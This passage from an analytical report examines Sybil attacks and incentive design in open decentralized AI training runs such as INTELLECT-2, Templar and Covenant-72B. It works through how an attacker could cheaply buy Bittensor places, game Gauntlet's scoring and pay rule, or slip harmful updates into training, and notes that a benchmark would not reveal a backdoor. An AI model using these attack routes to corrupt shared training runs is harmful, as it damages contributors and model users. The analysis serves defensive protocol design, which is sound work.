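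A better seed would include a random number that nobody knows until registration has closed. Lihu and colleagues do something similar by excluding tickets bought after a training task appears. They select among the rest using the hash of the block that contains the task, which buyers can't predict. The system also assigns the work, so participants can't give themselves the same work under several names and do it only once.

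### The limitations that Prime Intellect acknowledged

Jaghouar and colleagues focus their discussion of design trade-offs on the parts of the system that Prime Intellect ran itself, including the orchestrator and the discovery service, a directory where new machines registered. Running these centrally made coordination simpler, but a failure in either could stop the run, and the arrangement limited how far the system could grow. They concede that it also required a degree of trust that might not suit a more open network.

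Prime Intellect planned to replace these servers with a directory spread across participants' machines, like the one in Agora. That would remove a single point of failure, but it would also let an attacker use false identities to take many places in the directory and then hide or misdirect other members.

The other limitation, on hardware, was that the worker software needed direct control of Docker, a program that runs packaged software, so it could not run in many rented environments. The company was developing a version that could.

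The paper's discussion doesn't mention the stake, the whitelist or false identities. The operator owned the validators, and the paper describes no way to appeal their decisions. This mattered little because the tokens were free, but people who had paid for their deposits would want to know who could take them.

### Deposits combined with reputation

The calculations so far treat each task as a separate bet. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) instead models providers who stay for a long time and can lose future income as well as a deposit. The paper covers networks that pay members to supply services such as storage, wireless coverage or computing.

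In the model, a provider must put up a minimum stake S to join. If it fails a check, the network takes a fraction λ of the stake, and the provider must top it up before working again. The provider also goes on probation at lower pay until it passes enough checks to return to good standing. A provider that leaves gets its stake back after a lock-up period.

Qazi divides what a provider gains by cheating by the detection gap, which is how much more likely a cheat is to fail a check than an honest provider. The largest value of this ratio, over all the ways and circumstances of cheating, is the deterrence ratio Γ. The main result is that honesty is always the best choice if and only if

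λS + δΦ ≥ Γ

Here Φ is the smallest future income, across all levels of standing, that a provider loses by failing a check instead of passing it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the provider values the next period's income relative to this period's. The result also assumes that honest providers earn enough to stay.

With the figures from the start of this section, cheating saves $2, the detection gap is 5% and Γ is $40. Without a reputation system, a fully slashed stake must therefore be $40, which is $2.20 more than before because Qazi's providers are still paid for the period in which they fail. Slashing only half the stake would require an $80 stake for the same penalty, so Qazi's cheapest design slashes all of it.

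Probation lets the network require a smaller stake, but the network has to pay providers more. In Qazi's worked example, honest service costs 10 units per period, Γ is 20 and the stake can't exceed 10. The threat of probation has to make up the difference, so providers in good standing must earn about 10.5 units more than those on probation. Probation pay is 13.5 and normal pay is about 24. An honest provider, who fails 5% of checks by mistake, receives 23.5 units per period on average. If the network could require a stake of 20, it could pay 15 and do without probation.

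A longer probation can even weaken the incentive. If pay stays equally low until probation ends, a provider at the start gains little by passing the next check. In the example, five steps of probation would deter a third less than one step. Qazi finds that a single step is cheapest.

Probation is also useless if a provider can escape it by returning under a new name. Qazi therefore requires re-entry to cost more than the provider gains by escaping. That cost includes setting up the new identity, losing income while the first deposit is still locked up, and paying a second deposit, even though the provider gets the second deposit back if it avoids further penalties. A longer lock-up helps only up to a point, and it also discourages honest newcomers.

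The model also assumes that each machine has only one identity. Qazi calls this a strong assumption for some networks and suggests enforcing it with keys built into the hardware. Operators can't easily do this with ordinary graphics cards. Without enforcement, one machine could hold several identities and use a fresh one whenever another was on probation. The theorem shows how to keep a known set of machines honest, but preventing Sybil attacks requires some other method.

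According to Qazi, the hardest networks to protect are those that check samples of computing work, as INTELLECT-2 did. As low-effort imitations of honest work improve, the gap between a cheater's and an honest contributor's chance of failing a check shrinks towards zero, and the stake needed to deter cheating grows without limit. If the gap reaches zero, no stake or reward can deter cheating. This may have been true of false scores in INTELLECT-2. Qazi advises such networks to improve verification before anything else, and cites TOPLOC as an example of current work.

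Qazi doesn't test this theory on a running network, and experience elsewhere is a reason for caution. Filecoin, a storage network, slashes deposits when a provider fails to prove that it still holds its files, and Helium, a wireless network, has members check one another's coverage. Qazi notes that both have suffered substantial attacks from people who faked their locations or bought their own services to collect rewards.

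### Honest workers who lose their deposits

Checks sometimes fail honest work. If validators examine 5% of files, catch every false one they examine, and wrongly fail 1% of the honest ones they examine, honest workers lose the deposit on average once in 2,000 tasks. The necessary deposit rises slightly, to $38.20, and the errors cost an honest worker about two cents per task out of a profit of 20 cents. This is tolerable on average, but someone who does 1,000 tasks has a 39% chance of losing the deposit at least once. If validators wrongly failed 20% of the honest files they examined, the necessary deposit would be $47.80, and honest workers would lose an average of 30 cents per task and leave, while cheats might stay.

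INTELLECT-2 had several safeguards against penalizing honest workers by mistake. A damaged download of the model would have produced answers that failed the TOPLOC check, so each worker compared the file's checksum with a published one and discarded the file if they differed. TOPLOC also allowed for rounding differences. But honest workers could still have failed another rule, which was meant to stop workers from cutting answers short. Validators required the model to have given the end of the answer a probability above 10%, unless the answer had reached the maximum length. Models pick tokens partly by chance, so an honest answer will occasionally end where the probability was only 5%. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how often validators rejected honest files, and a single rejection was enough for eviction.

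An operator can match the penalty to the fault. Lihu and colleagues suggest taking about 10% of the deposit from participants who are offline when selected, and all of it from those who send harmful updates. Reducing every penalty would not help, because the amount at risk has to stay large enough to deter cheating. A second validator could repeat the check before any slashing. If mistakes were independent, this would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.01%. A second check would not correct a faulty rule, since both validators would apply it in the same way.

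### Contributors without money and tokens without a stable price

A deposit favours people with savings. Jaghouar and colleagues' launch announcement for INTELLECT-2 said that four consumer RTX 3090 cards were enough to contribute. The owner of such a machine could easily afford a $38 stake but might struggle to pay $988, while a well-funded attacker could pay that twenty times over. Qazi's model ignores this problem by assuming that providers can always replace a slashed deposit immediately.

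Prime Intellect avoided the problem by giving the deposit away, which removed most of its deterrent effect. Lending the deposit also weakens deterrence, because the lender bears the loss. An operator could instead hold back a newcomer's first earnings until they add up to the deposit, which would take 18 tasks at $2.20 each. Validators would have to check newcomers much more often at first, because the required chance of detection, c/(S + r), starts at 91% and falls to 15% after five tasks and about 8% after ten. The newcomer would need no savings but would work without pay for a while, as would an attacker under each identity.

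The value of a deposit in a network's own token also changes with the token's price. For 200 tokens to be worth $37.80, each must be worth about 19 cents. If the price fell from 25 cents to 12.5, the deposit would shrink from $50 to $25, and validators would have to catch 7.4% of false work instead of 3.8%. If the price rose sharply, newcomers could no longer afford to join, and a wrongful penalty would hurt more. Successful sabotage might also lower the price, making the remaining deposits a weaker deterrent.

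The simplest remedy is to fix the deposit in dollars and adjust the number of tokens as their price moves, or to take deposits in a currency with a stable value. The operator then needs a reliable price source, and contributors may have to top up their deposits if the token's price falls. Lihu and colleagues adjust the price of tickets every 144 blocks for a different purpose, to keep about 40,960 tickets in circulation. An attacker who buys many tickets makes the next ones more expensive, but honest participants have to pay the higher price too.

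### Prime Intellect's later projects

In June 2025, soon after INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect ran another open project, SYNTHETIC-2, which generated worked solutions to reasoning problems for use as training data. The company promised "no waitlist, no permission required" and no limit on how much computing power anyone could contribute. Each machine in a group ran part of a large model, and if an answer failed verification, the software replayed the work stage by stage to find the first machine at fault. The announcement says that machine would lose its reward and doesn't mention a deposit. If there was no deposit, only a high chance of detection would have deterred cheating. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), more than 1,250 graphics chips joined in three days and the project produced four million solutions.

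Prime Intellect planned to use the SYNTHETIC-2 problems in another distributed training run. Its next large model, INTELLECT-3, came out in November 2025. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the company's own software, and Prime Intellect says it used 512 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. From the SYNTHETIC-2 release to June 2026, the company's blog lists no new run that outsiders could join with their machines. The company instead asked the public for training problems and tests through a site called the Environments Hub.

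By July 2026, Prime Intellect's main business was a cloud platform where customers adapt existing open models (SiliconANGLE, *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform*, 2026). In October, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) described more than 2,000 AI agents working together on the company's own servers and software. INTELLECT-2 remains the company's only documented training run in which contributors put up a stake, and they had received that stake for free.

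## Paid places and rankings in the Templar runs

Contributors to the Templar runs paid a nonrefundable fee for one of a limited number of places, and could lose that place by earning less than the other holders. The team behind the runs, called Templar AI in 2025 and Covenant AI by 2026, used this arrangement for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and then for Covenant-72B.

Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work in its own currency, TAO. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 of them in March 2026. Templar's was Subnet 3. Peers in each subnet do the work, and validators score it. The peers get 41% of the new tokens a subnet receives, the validators get 41% and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

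### Buying a place and keeping it

A subnet has 256 places by default, which peers and validators share, and its owner can reduce the number to 64. Bittensor's *Mining*, a guide for new participants, explains that a key can hold only one place in each subnet. Someone with twenty keys can still buy twenty places.

Under the default settings in Bittensor's *Registration burn*, each purchase of a place raises the fee by 26%. While nobody buys, the fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. It stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO.

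Once a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the participant who earns least. Newcomers are protected from removal for 4,096 blocks, about 13.7 hours, and many subnets set a longer period. If two participants tie for the lowest earnings, the older one is removed first. According to Bittensor's *immunity_period*, the chain starts removing the lowest-earning protected participants when only about ten unprotected ones remain.

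These rules are newer than Covenant-72B. Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments* dates the continuous fee to April 2026, a month after the report on the model. Previously, owners could set fees between 0.1 and 1 TAO, and the network capped entries per interval. The calculations below therefore show what an attacker would face now, and may not match what Templar's contributors paid.

### Taking many places quickly

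If the fee starts at F and one buyer takes k places in quick succession, the total is

F × (1.26ᵏ − 1) / 0.26

This ignores the fee's decay between purchases, which is only about 0.2% per block. Twenty purchases take at most a few minutes. Bittensor's *max_regs_per_block* gives a default limit of one per 12-second block, though *Neuron Registration*, from the network-tracking site Taostats, says several can go through in the same block.

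A buyer who spreads out purchases pays far less. According to Bittensor's *burn_half_life*, the fee stays level at 60 purchases a day, or one every 24 minutes, because it has just enough time to fall back between purchases. The table assumes a starting fee of 1 TAO and no other buyers.

| Places | Total fee, all at once | Total fee, one every 24 minutes | Time the slower way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 TAO | 1 TAO | none |
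| 5 | 8.4 TAO | 5 TAO | 1.6 hours |
| 10 | 35 TAO | 10 TAO | 3.6 hours |
| 20 | 387 TAO | 20 TAO | 7.6 hours |
| 30 | 1,387 TAO | 30 TAO | 11.6 hours |

The 100 TAO ceiling applies from the 21st place. At $300 per TAO, roughly the price in April 2026, twenty places cost $116,000 if bought in a rush and $6,000 if bought over a working day. The attacker doesn't need to rush, because the first place is still protected when a buyer at the slower pace gets the thirtieth. The rising fee is effective against a sudden flood of identities but does little against someone who can spread the purchases over a day.

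The starting fee matters even more. In a subnet that nobody wants to join, it stays at 0.0005 TAO. Buying twenty places at once then costs 0.19 TAO, or about $58, and buying fifty over twenty hours costs $7.50. In a popular subnet, the fee should settle near what a place is worth to the next newcomer, and other people's purchases also raise it. Paid places therefore make identities expensive to acquire only when honest people are competing for them.

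Long protection periods, which are meant to help newcomers, also help someone buying in bulk. If an owner sets the period to five days, a buyer who takes 60 places a day can hold about 245 protected places after four days. Each purchase in a full subnet removes the weakest unprotected participant, so the buyer would have displaced nearly all the established peers outside roughly the top ten. Those peers could rejoin by paying the fee again.

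Owners can also let newcomers enter by solving a computational puzzle, an option that is off by default. Bittensor's *network_pow_registration_allowed* describes the puzzle, which a machine solves by repeated guessing, with no fee. Each solution makes the next puzzle 26% harder, but Bittensor's *difficulty* explains that it does not change the fee for paid entry. If an owner allows both routes, an attacker can therefore enter 60 times a day by each without causing a lasting increase in the fee or the difficulty.

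A fee can't discipline peers after entry, because they have already paid it. Owners can now turn part of it into a deposit. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* suggests, for general use, locking 75% of the fee and releasing one token for each token the peer earns. If validators stop scoring a peer, the rest stays locked. A false identity that did no work would lose the whole fee, while one that trained properly would eventually recover 75% of it. This option is also off by default, and it wouldn't stop an attacker willing to do honest work before attacking.

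### Scoring an update

A place on Subnet 3 gave a peer the chance to submit updates, but Gauntlet determined which of them entered the average. Besides testing whether peers had trained on their assigned text, it ranked them by how much their updates improved the model on random text. In the 2025 paper on the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues measure this as the fall in the loss L, the model's prediction error, on a random batch of text D when a validator applies one peer's update Δ to the parameters θ:

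score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The factor β shrinks the update because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of many. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

These scores vary widely from round to round, even for a peer that changes nothing, and the validators could test only five peers per round. Templar therefore used only the order of the five peers' scores, which it entered into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when it outranks others, and rises more when those others have high ratings. The ratings put all peers on the same scale, including those never tested together.

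In simulations, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon earned a clearly better rating than one that trained on 400,000. A peer whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date quickly fell behind. The ranking thus favors peers that contribute more computing power, which an attacker must split when it runs several identities on one machine.

Validators also ran lighter checks on a larger group of peers, which always included those currently in the average. They checked that each update had arrived in the short window at the end of the round and had the right format, and they compared a few numbers from the peer's copy of the model with their own. Each failure cut the peer's running score μ on the assigned-text test by a quarter, so four failures in a row left less than a third of the original score.

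The final score, which decided who was in the top fifteen, was the rating multiplied by μ.

Because validators test only a few peers at a time, a peer can go untested for several rounds. If 25 peers are active and validators test five at random each round, a given peer has an 11% chance of going untested for ten rounds. A peer that has earned a good rating could send subtly harmful updates during that time. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a bad update can enter the average before the sender's score falls. Rescaling the updates limits the damage from any one update.

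### One machine under several names

Copying is the easiest way to fill several places. Every peer published its update in cloud storage that the others could read, so a peer could have downloaded another's good update and submitted it as its own before the window closed. The assigned-text test catches plain copies like this, and it also catches one update sent under several keys.

A partial copy might do better. The test records only whether the update helped more on the assigned text than on random text, not by how much. An attacker could train briefly on each key's assigned text and add the result to a strong update copied from someone else. The copied part would raise the rating, and the attacker's own part might be enough to keep μ positive. Lidin and colleagues did not test this, and it would require copying very quickly.

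An operator who split one machine's time honestly among five keys would pass the assigned-text test under every key. But each update would rest on a fifth of the training, so all five should rank below peers that use a whole machine. If thirty strong peers competed for the fifteen slots in the average, the five weak ones would have no influence, but if there were only ten strong peers, all five would get in. Because Templar rescaled the updates, one machine would then supply a third of the average.

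The payment rule has a similar weakness. Before squaring the scores, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest one:

peer's share of pay = (its score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all peers

If three peers score 10, 9 and 8, they receive 80%, 20% and nothing. If the owner of the second peer registers a useless fourth one that scores 0, the shares become 41%, 33%, 26% and nothing. The extra peer raises its owner's income by two thirds and reduces the best peer's. This works only if no peer already scores near zero, and a subnet with idle places usually has one that does.

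The ranking does not stop an attacker who gives each identity a full machine. An attacker with 20 good machines would earn 20 good ratings, and Gauntlet does not test whether the machines belong to the same person.

### Who took part in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used the same scoring system and averaged the updates of up to twenty peers. Lidin and colleagues report that, on average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 of them. The rejected peers had failed a check or sent work that looked poor or copied. The team set the rewards to keep slightly more peers active than there were slots, so a replacement was ready when a peer left.

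These figures suggest that there was little competition. Validators turned away seven or eight updates per round, yet on average three of the twenty slots stayed empty. Bittensor's limit of 256 places can hardly have limited participation either, since only about 24 peers were active. The team had planned for more peers. With so few, it needed more rounds to get through the planned amount of text, so it had to hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run.

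With 17 honest peers in the average, an attacker could have added three identities without outranking anyone and made up 15% of it. To make up a third, the attacker would have needed to take seven of the twenty slots and outrank at least four honest peers. Running seven competitive peers would have taken 56 B200s, Nvidia's high-end data-centre chips. The fee is a much smaller obstacle than the chips, since the seven places would cost between $2,100 and $4,700 at a starting fee of 1 TAO under the current rules.

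Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because they counted numbered places on the blockchain, and a place can pass from one owner to another. But one person can hold several places, so the number of people could also be below 70. The blockchain records which wallet owns each key, so an outsider could group some of the places by wallet, but not those of an attacker who uses a new wallet for each one.

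Covenant-72B performed well for a model trained in an open run. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience, which had processed 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2%. So no participant severely damaged Covenant-72B's general ability, though the exam would probably not reveal a backdoor. The report describes no deliberate attack on the run.

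### IOTA and the return to smaller machines

Every peer in Covenant-72B had to hold the complete model, so each needed eight large chips. This kept out ordinary contributors but also made each effective false identity expensive. Another Bittensor project, Subnet 9, moved away from requiring complete models. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that its participants had each trained a whole model alone since 2024, and the best model won all the rewards. This encouraged people to keep good models to themselves.

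IOTA splits one model among the participants, as the Pluralis runs did, and pays each of them for its part. Entering the same model twice in a winner-takes-all contest gains nothing, but under IOTA a second identity can earn its own pay, and it needs a much smaller machine. One identity's contribution is also harder to measure, because each participant's work depends on that of others along the chain, whereas Gauntlet's loss test needs only one peer's update and a copy of the model.

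### Who holds the stake

Validators also have places, and their influence depends on their stake, the amount of TAO and subnet tokens that they hold or that other people assign to them. By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake may score peers, and the network ignores everyone else's scores, according to Bittensor's *max_validators*.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how unevenly this stake was distributed. They collected 6.7 million daily records of stake, rewards and scores from the 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and they held less than half in only three subnets.

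Some of this concentration comes from the counting method. The largest subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but a subnet never has more than 256 places at once, so the totals must include thousands of participants who had left. One percent of 10,000 wallets is 100, a large share of the current places. Most wallets also belonged to peers, who don't need much stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is a very high concentration. If some large holders used several wallets, control was more concentrated than these figures show.

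Lui and Sun also found that peers' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their scores (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. But the correlation alone doesn't show that stake increases rewards, because Bittensor adds a peer's rewards to its stake. Peers that earn a lot would end up with a lot of stake even if it gave them no advantage.

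To reduce the danger of a takeover, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. The cap would also be vulnerable to false identities, because a large holder could divide its stake among several wallets, each below the limit. The holder would have to pay for a place for each wallet, at the fees calculated above.

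The records end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and they predate the paper on Templar's 1.2-billion-parameter run. Both researchers work at FLock.io, which is developing its own decentralised AI system. Their results show how concentrated Bittensor was in early 2025 but don't establish who controlled Templar's subnet during Covenant-72B.

### What validators and owners control

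When several validators score the same peer, Bittensor combines the scores using Yuma Consensus, a rule meant to resist a dishonest minority. The rule lowers any score above the stake-weighted median to that median. If a validator with 60% of the stake gives a peer 0.1 and the others give it 0.5, the peer's score is 0.1. The rule therefore protects peers from a validator with 30% of the stake but not from one with 60%, which can decide what every peer earns.

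In Templar's 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake also published the list of peers whose updates entered the average and the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. This arrangement kept the system simple. Other peers had to follow the list or their copies of the model would drift and their scores would fall. Someone who acquired the largest stake could have listed their own peers even if those peers had not earned high ratings. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could spread this role among more validators.

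Validators can also stop paying a whole subnet by giving all the weight to the owner's key, which makes the network destroy the peers' rewards. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* calls coordinated use of this method a critical way to limit the economic impact of subnets that harm the network. Templar used it between training runs. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that there was no model to train, so the team withheld nearly all rewards and paid the rest to the winner of an engineering contest. The top participant was earning about $5,000 a day. Places that pay nothing are worth little, so an attacker might get them cheaply before the next run begins.

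Entry to the subnet is permissionless in the sense that nobody reviews applicants, but the owner sets the published conditions. Bittensor's *Hyperparameters* lists the settings an owner can change, including the minimum and maximum fee, the rate at which the fee rises and falls, the length of protection and the number of places. An owner who set the minimum fee to 100 TAO would effectively close the subnet to most people without refusing anyone.

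### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network while presenting it as decentralised. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the team's control of its community channels and sold tokens to pressure it. Dare also said that Steeves dominated the three-person group that jointly approves changes to the network's software.

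Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend a subnet's payments and had not forced the team out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's current settings include a switch that can cut off a subnet's share of new TAO, and only the network's central governance can use it. This is not evidence that Steeves could have cut a subnet off alone in April, or that he did.

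Dare's conduct also drew criticism. CryptoSlate reported that he had sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, or more than $12 million, before the announcement. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and then recovered slightly. Such a fall makes places cheaper in dollars for an attacker and reduces the income that keeps honest peers in the run.

Steeves announced that Bittensor would introduce "lock-based subnet ownership", which would tie control of a subnet to how long its backers commit their tokens. Holders could also move their support to another team. The change would make it harder for an owner to sell up without warning. But if enough locked tokens can transfer ownership, a wealthy attacker could gain control of the fee, the protection period and the number of places without buying a place as a peer.

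Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work on decentralised training outside Bittensor. Bittensor had collected the entry fees, kept the list of places and paid the peers, so a new run elsewhere would need another way to do each.

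## Trial work and reputation

A run outside Bittensor could require newcomers to contribute computing instead of money. Each newcomer would work for a trial period, and its updates would affect the model only after other peers had checked that work. An honest volunteer would need no savings to join, and an attacker who wanted twenty places would have to do twenty machines' work.

### How a trial works

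Gorbunov and colleagues designed their protocol for a fixed list of peers, which shrinks whenever the peers expel a cheat. An appendix adds rules for letting strangers join midway:

1. A newcomer starts with an empty public record and counts as untrusted.
2. At every step it computes a gradient, the direction in which its batch of examples would adjust the model. The protocol chooses the batch. The newcomer signs a digital fingerprint of the gradient and adds it to its record.
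3. The other peers leave the gradient out of the average. An untrusted peer also can't combine other peers' gradients or act as a validator.
4. Randomly chosen validators recompute some of the newcomer's gradients. If a fingerprint is wrong, the peers ban the newcomer.
5. After T approved entries the newcomer becomes trusted, and its gradients count.
6. It must still record a fingerprint at every step. One missing or false entry gets it banned.

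The run tests at most half as many untrusted peers as it has trusted ones, and the other untrusted peers wait in a queue. Without this cap, an attacker could add a thousand newcomers, so most of the random checks would fall on them and cheats among the trusted peers would go unchecked.

The cap also means that a run needs some trusted peers to start, since half of zero is zero. Somebody has to pick these founders, which brings back a small whitelist. Four honest founders could grow to more than 60 trusted peers in seven successive trials.

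Free keys can still fill the queue and delay honest newcomers who arrive after them. Suppose a run has 16 trusted peers, eight places for newcomers and one check per step. A third of the checks fall on newcomers, so removing a thousand false keys that do no work takes about 3,000 steps.

### Why splitting a machine fails

Suppose an attacker has one graphics card and two identities. At each step the card computes the gradient for the first identity with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. The other identity reports a made-up fingerprint. The expected number of identities that survive T checks is

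pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

If T is 1, the expected number of admitted identities is always 1, so the attacker loses nothing by splitting a card's time among several. If T is 13 and the card divides its time equally between two identities, the expected number falls to 1/4,096. Even a card that spends 90% of its time on one identity has only a 25% chance of getting that identity admitted. The attacker therefore does best by giving each identity a whole machine.

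Two identities must not be able to share one calculation, so the protocol derives each peer's batch from a random number and the peer's place in the list. A gradient computed for one identity is therefore wrong for any other.

### Where the 1% figure comes from

T must be long enough for training to recover from an attack before the banned attacker can earn trust again. Gorbunov and colleagues estimated the recovery time by training a small image classifier on 16 peers for 25,000 steps. In one test, three of the peers (19%) were malicious. They worked honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The attacks included sending the opposite of the true gradient, training on wrong labels, and making small coordinated changes that stayed within the normal variation between peers. One validator per step was enough to defeat all of these attacks.

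Based on the speed of recovery, the researchers concluded that a trial lasting 1% of the training time, or 250 steps, would be enough in that setting. With one validator per step and three dishonest peers out of 16, an honest validator checks a given peer about once every 20 steps, so 250 steps correspond to a T of about 13.

Recovery took longer with seven malicious peers out of 16, but a trial lasting 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery, both for the image classifier and for the language model ALBERT-large. In a larger test with 31 malicious peers out of 64, the honest peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps.

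Membership was fixed in all these experiments, so no peer joined during training and no banned attacker came back under a new key. The 1% figure is inferred from recovery times in a small model, and nobody has tested a trial of that length.

### What the trial does not guarantee

Gorbunov and colleagues call the method a heuristic and name three weaknesses. They prove that training succeeds with a fixed set of peers, but offer no such proof for a run that strangers can join.

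An attacker with one card has a 1 in 67 million chance of getting two identities through 13 checks each by luck, and can keep trying. A larger T makes the chance of success negligible.

Malicious validators can also save work by approving another peer's gradient without recomputing it, and use the free time to support more identities. If each peer acts as a validator one step in eight, seven machines can support about eight identities. The protocol is therefore safe only if attackers hold somewhat less than half of the computing power.

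The third weakness is that a banned attacker can always return with a new key by working honestly through another trial, so some harmful gradients will keep reaching the average. Training succeeded in the experiments despite this kind of disturbance, but the protocol can't remove it.

The checks also require honest machines to reproduce each other's gradients exactly, which Nous Research could not achieve in Psyche. They take a lot of computation when peers train alone for long stretches. In a run like Covenant-72B, recomputing one update would mean repeating thirty training steps on eight data-centre chips.

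### Tests that never end

Douceur's warning about testing newcomers one after another also applies to trials. If a trial ended after 250 steps, one card could pass it under a hundred identities in turn during a run of 25,000 steps.

Requiring a fingerprint at every step prevents this. All identities must produce different gradients for the same step for as long as they stay in the run, so the card stays tied to one name. Unlike the continuous storage tests that Douceur considered, this test is also useful, because a trusted peer's gradients improve the model. Agora's seven-hour entry phases, by contrast, test only a newcomer's connection.

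The strict rule is hard on volunteers. Peers in Pluralis-8B constantly left and rejoined, and this protocol would have made them repeat the trial each time. A gentler rule would let peers miss some steps, but attackers could use the same allowance. If a peer may miss half the steps, one machine can maintain two identities, and if it may miss a fifth, four machines can maintain five. The operator could avoid this by weighting each peer in proportion to the steps it completes.

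Unequal hardware causes a similar problem. Gorbunov and colleagues analyse a training run on identical computers. If an operator sets the workload so that a modest home graphics card can keep up, a card four times as fast can hold four trusted identities, as Douceur's argument predicts. Here too, weighting by completed work would remove the advantage, though the attacker would still have four votes in any decision made by counting peers.

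### Why newcomers pay dues

A trial wastes honest newcomers' work, which a community could avoid by trusting people until they cheat. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied whether online communities can do this when members can drop a bad name and return under a new one. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls returning under a new name in this way whitewashing.

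The 2001 paper models a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. Every player can look up what each name did in earlier rounds. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives.

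If names are permanent, full cooperation is stable because players can use the public record to punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. In a similar model (Loiseau 2016, *Network Economics*), players with a public record cooperate as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Without one, 100 players who each remember only their own encounters must value the next round at least 99.5% as much.

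Free names break this arrangement, since a cheat can take 2 points instead of 1 and come back as an innocent newcomer. The remedy is for established players to exploit newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to put up with it. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. If veterans exploit newcomers in a fraction q of their meetings, being a newcomer for one round is worth q(2 − α) points less than being a veteran. A cheat gains 1 point and, with probability 1 − α, is still around to suffer the loss, so cheating doesn't pay if

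(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and veterans must exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. The community then loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than distrusting newcomers until they have cooperated with established members. One alternative is to welcome newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. This works in a small group, but in a large one somebody makes a mistake nearly every round. An open training run has the same difficulty, because peers constantly crash or disconnect and the others can't always tell an accident from an attack.

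The proof also shows that the community loses least when whatever newcomers give up goes to the veterans. Nobody benefits from the trial work in Gorbunov and colleagues' scheme, because the peers discard the newcomers' gradients. A run like INTELLECT-2 could do better, since checking an answer there takes far less compute than generating it. The training cluster could use a newcomer's verified answers from the first day and hold back only the pay.

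An entry fee is another form of dues and, like a deposit, can exclude poor participants if it is large enough to deter wealthy ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as strongly as poor ones. With α at 0.1, a fee that deters the wealthy must be about 111 points. A poor player can expect only about 10 points from the whole game, and so stays away. Trial work excludes fewer people, but its burden is also uneven. The owner of a thousand cards hardly notices a trial that ties up one of them, while a volunteer with a single card contributes nothing until the trial ends.

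The dues become unnecessary if nobody can get a second identifier. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary issue each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per community, much as proof-of-personhood systems now do. The intermediary would sign the identifier without seeing it, as if signing the outside of an envelope with carbon paper inside. It would know who had received an identifier but not which one, though it could guess by watching which new identifier appeared just after a request. Members would therefore have to wait a random time before using theirs.

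### Copying a good reputation

Trial work relies on randomly chosen validators recomputing results. Where this takes too much compute, a run could let peers rate one another and calculate a score from the ratings, but false identities can then rate one another too.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric reputation function can withstand Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, so nobody has a special position. PageRank, the rule Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric.

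In a run with three peers, for example, A and B both vouch for C, so C has the highest score. B then creates three false identities, A′, B′ and C′, and has A′ and B′ vouch for C′. The ratings now form two identical patterns, so a symmetric function must give C′ the same score as C, and B controls an identity that ties for first place. The same attack works on a graph of any size and against any symmetric function, unless the function gives everyone the same score. According to Loiseau, the result holds even if the attacker may add only one identity.

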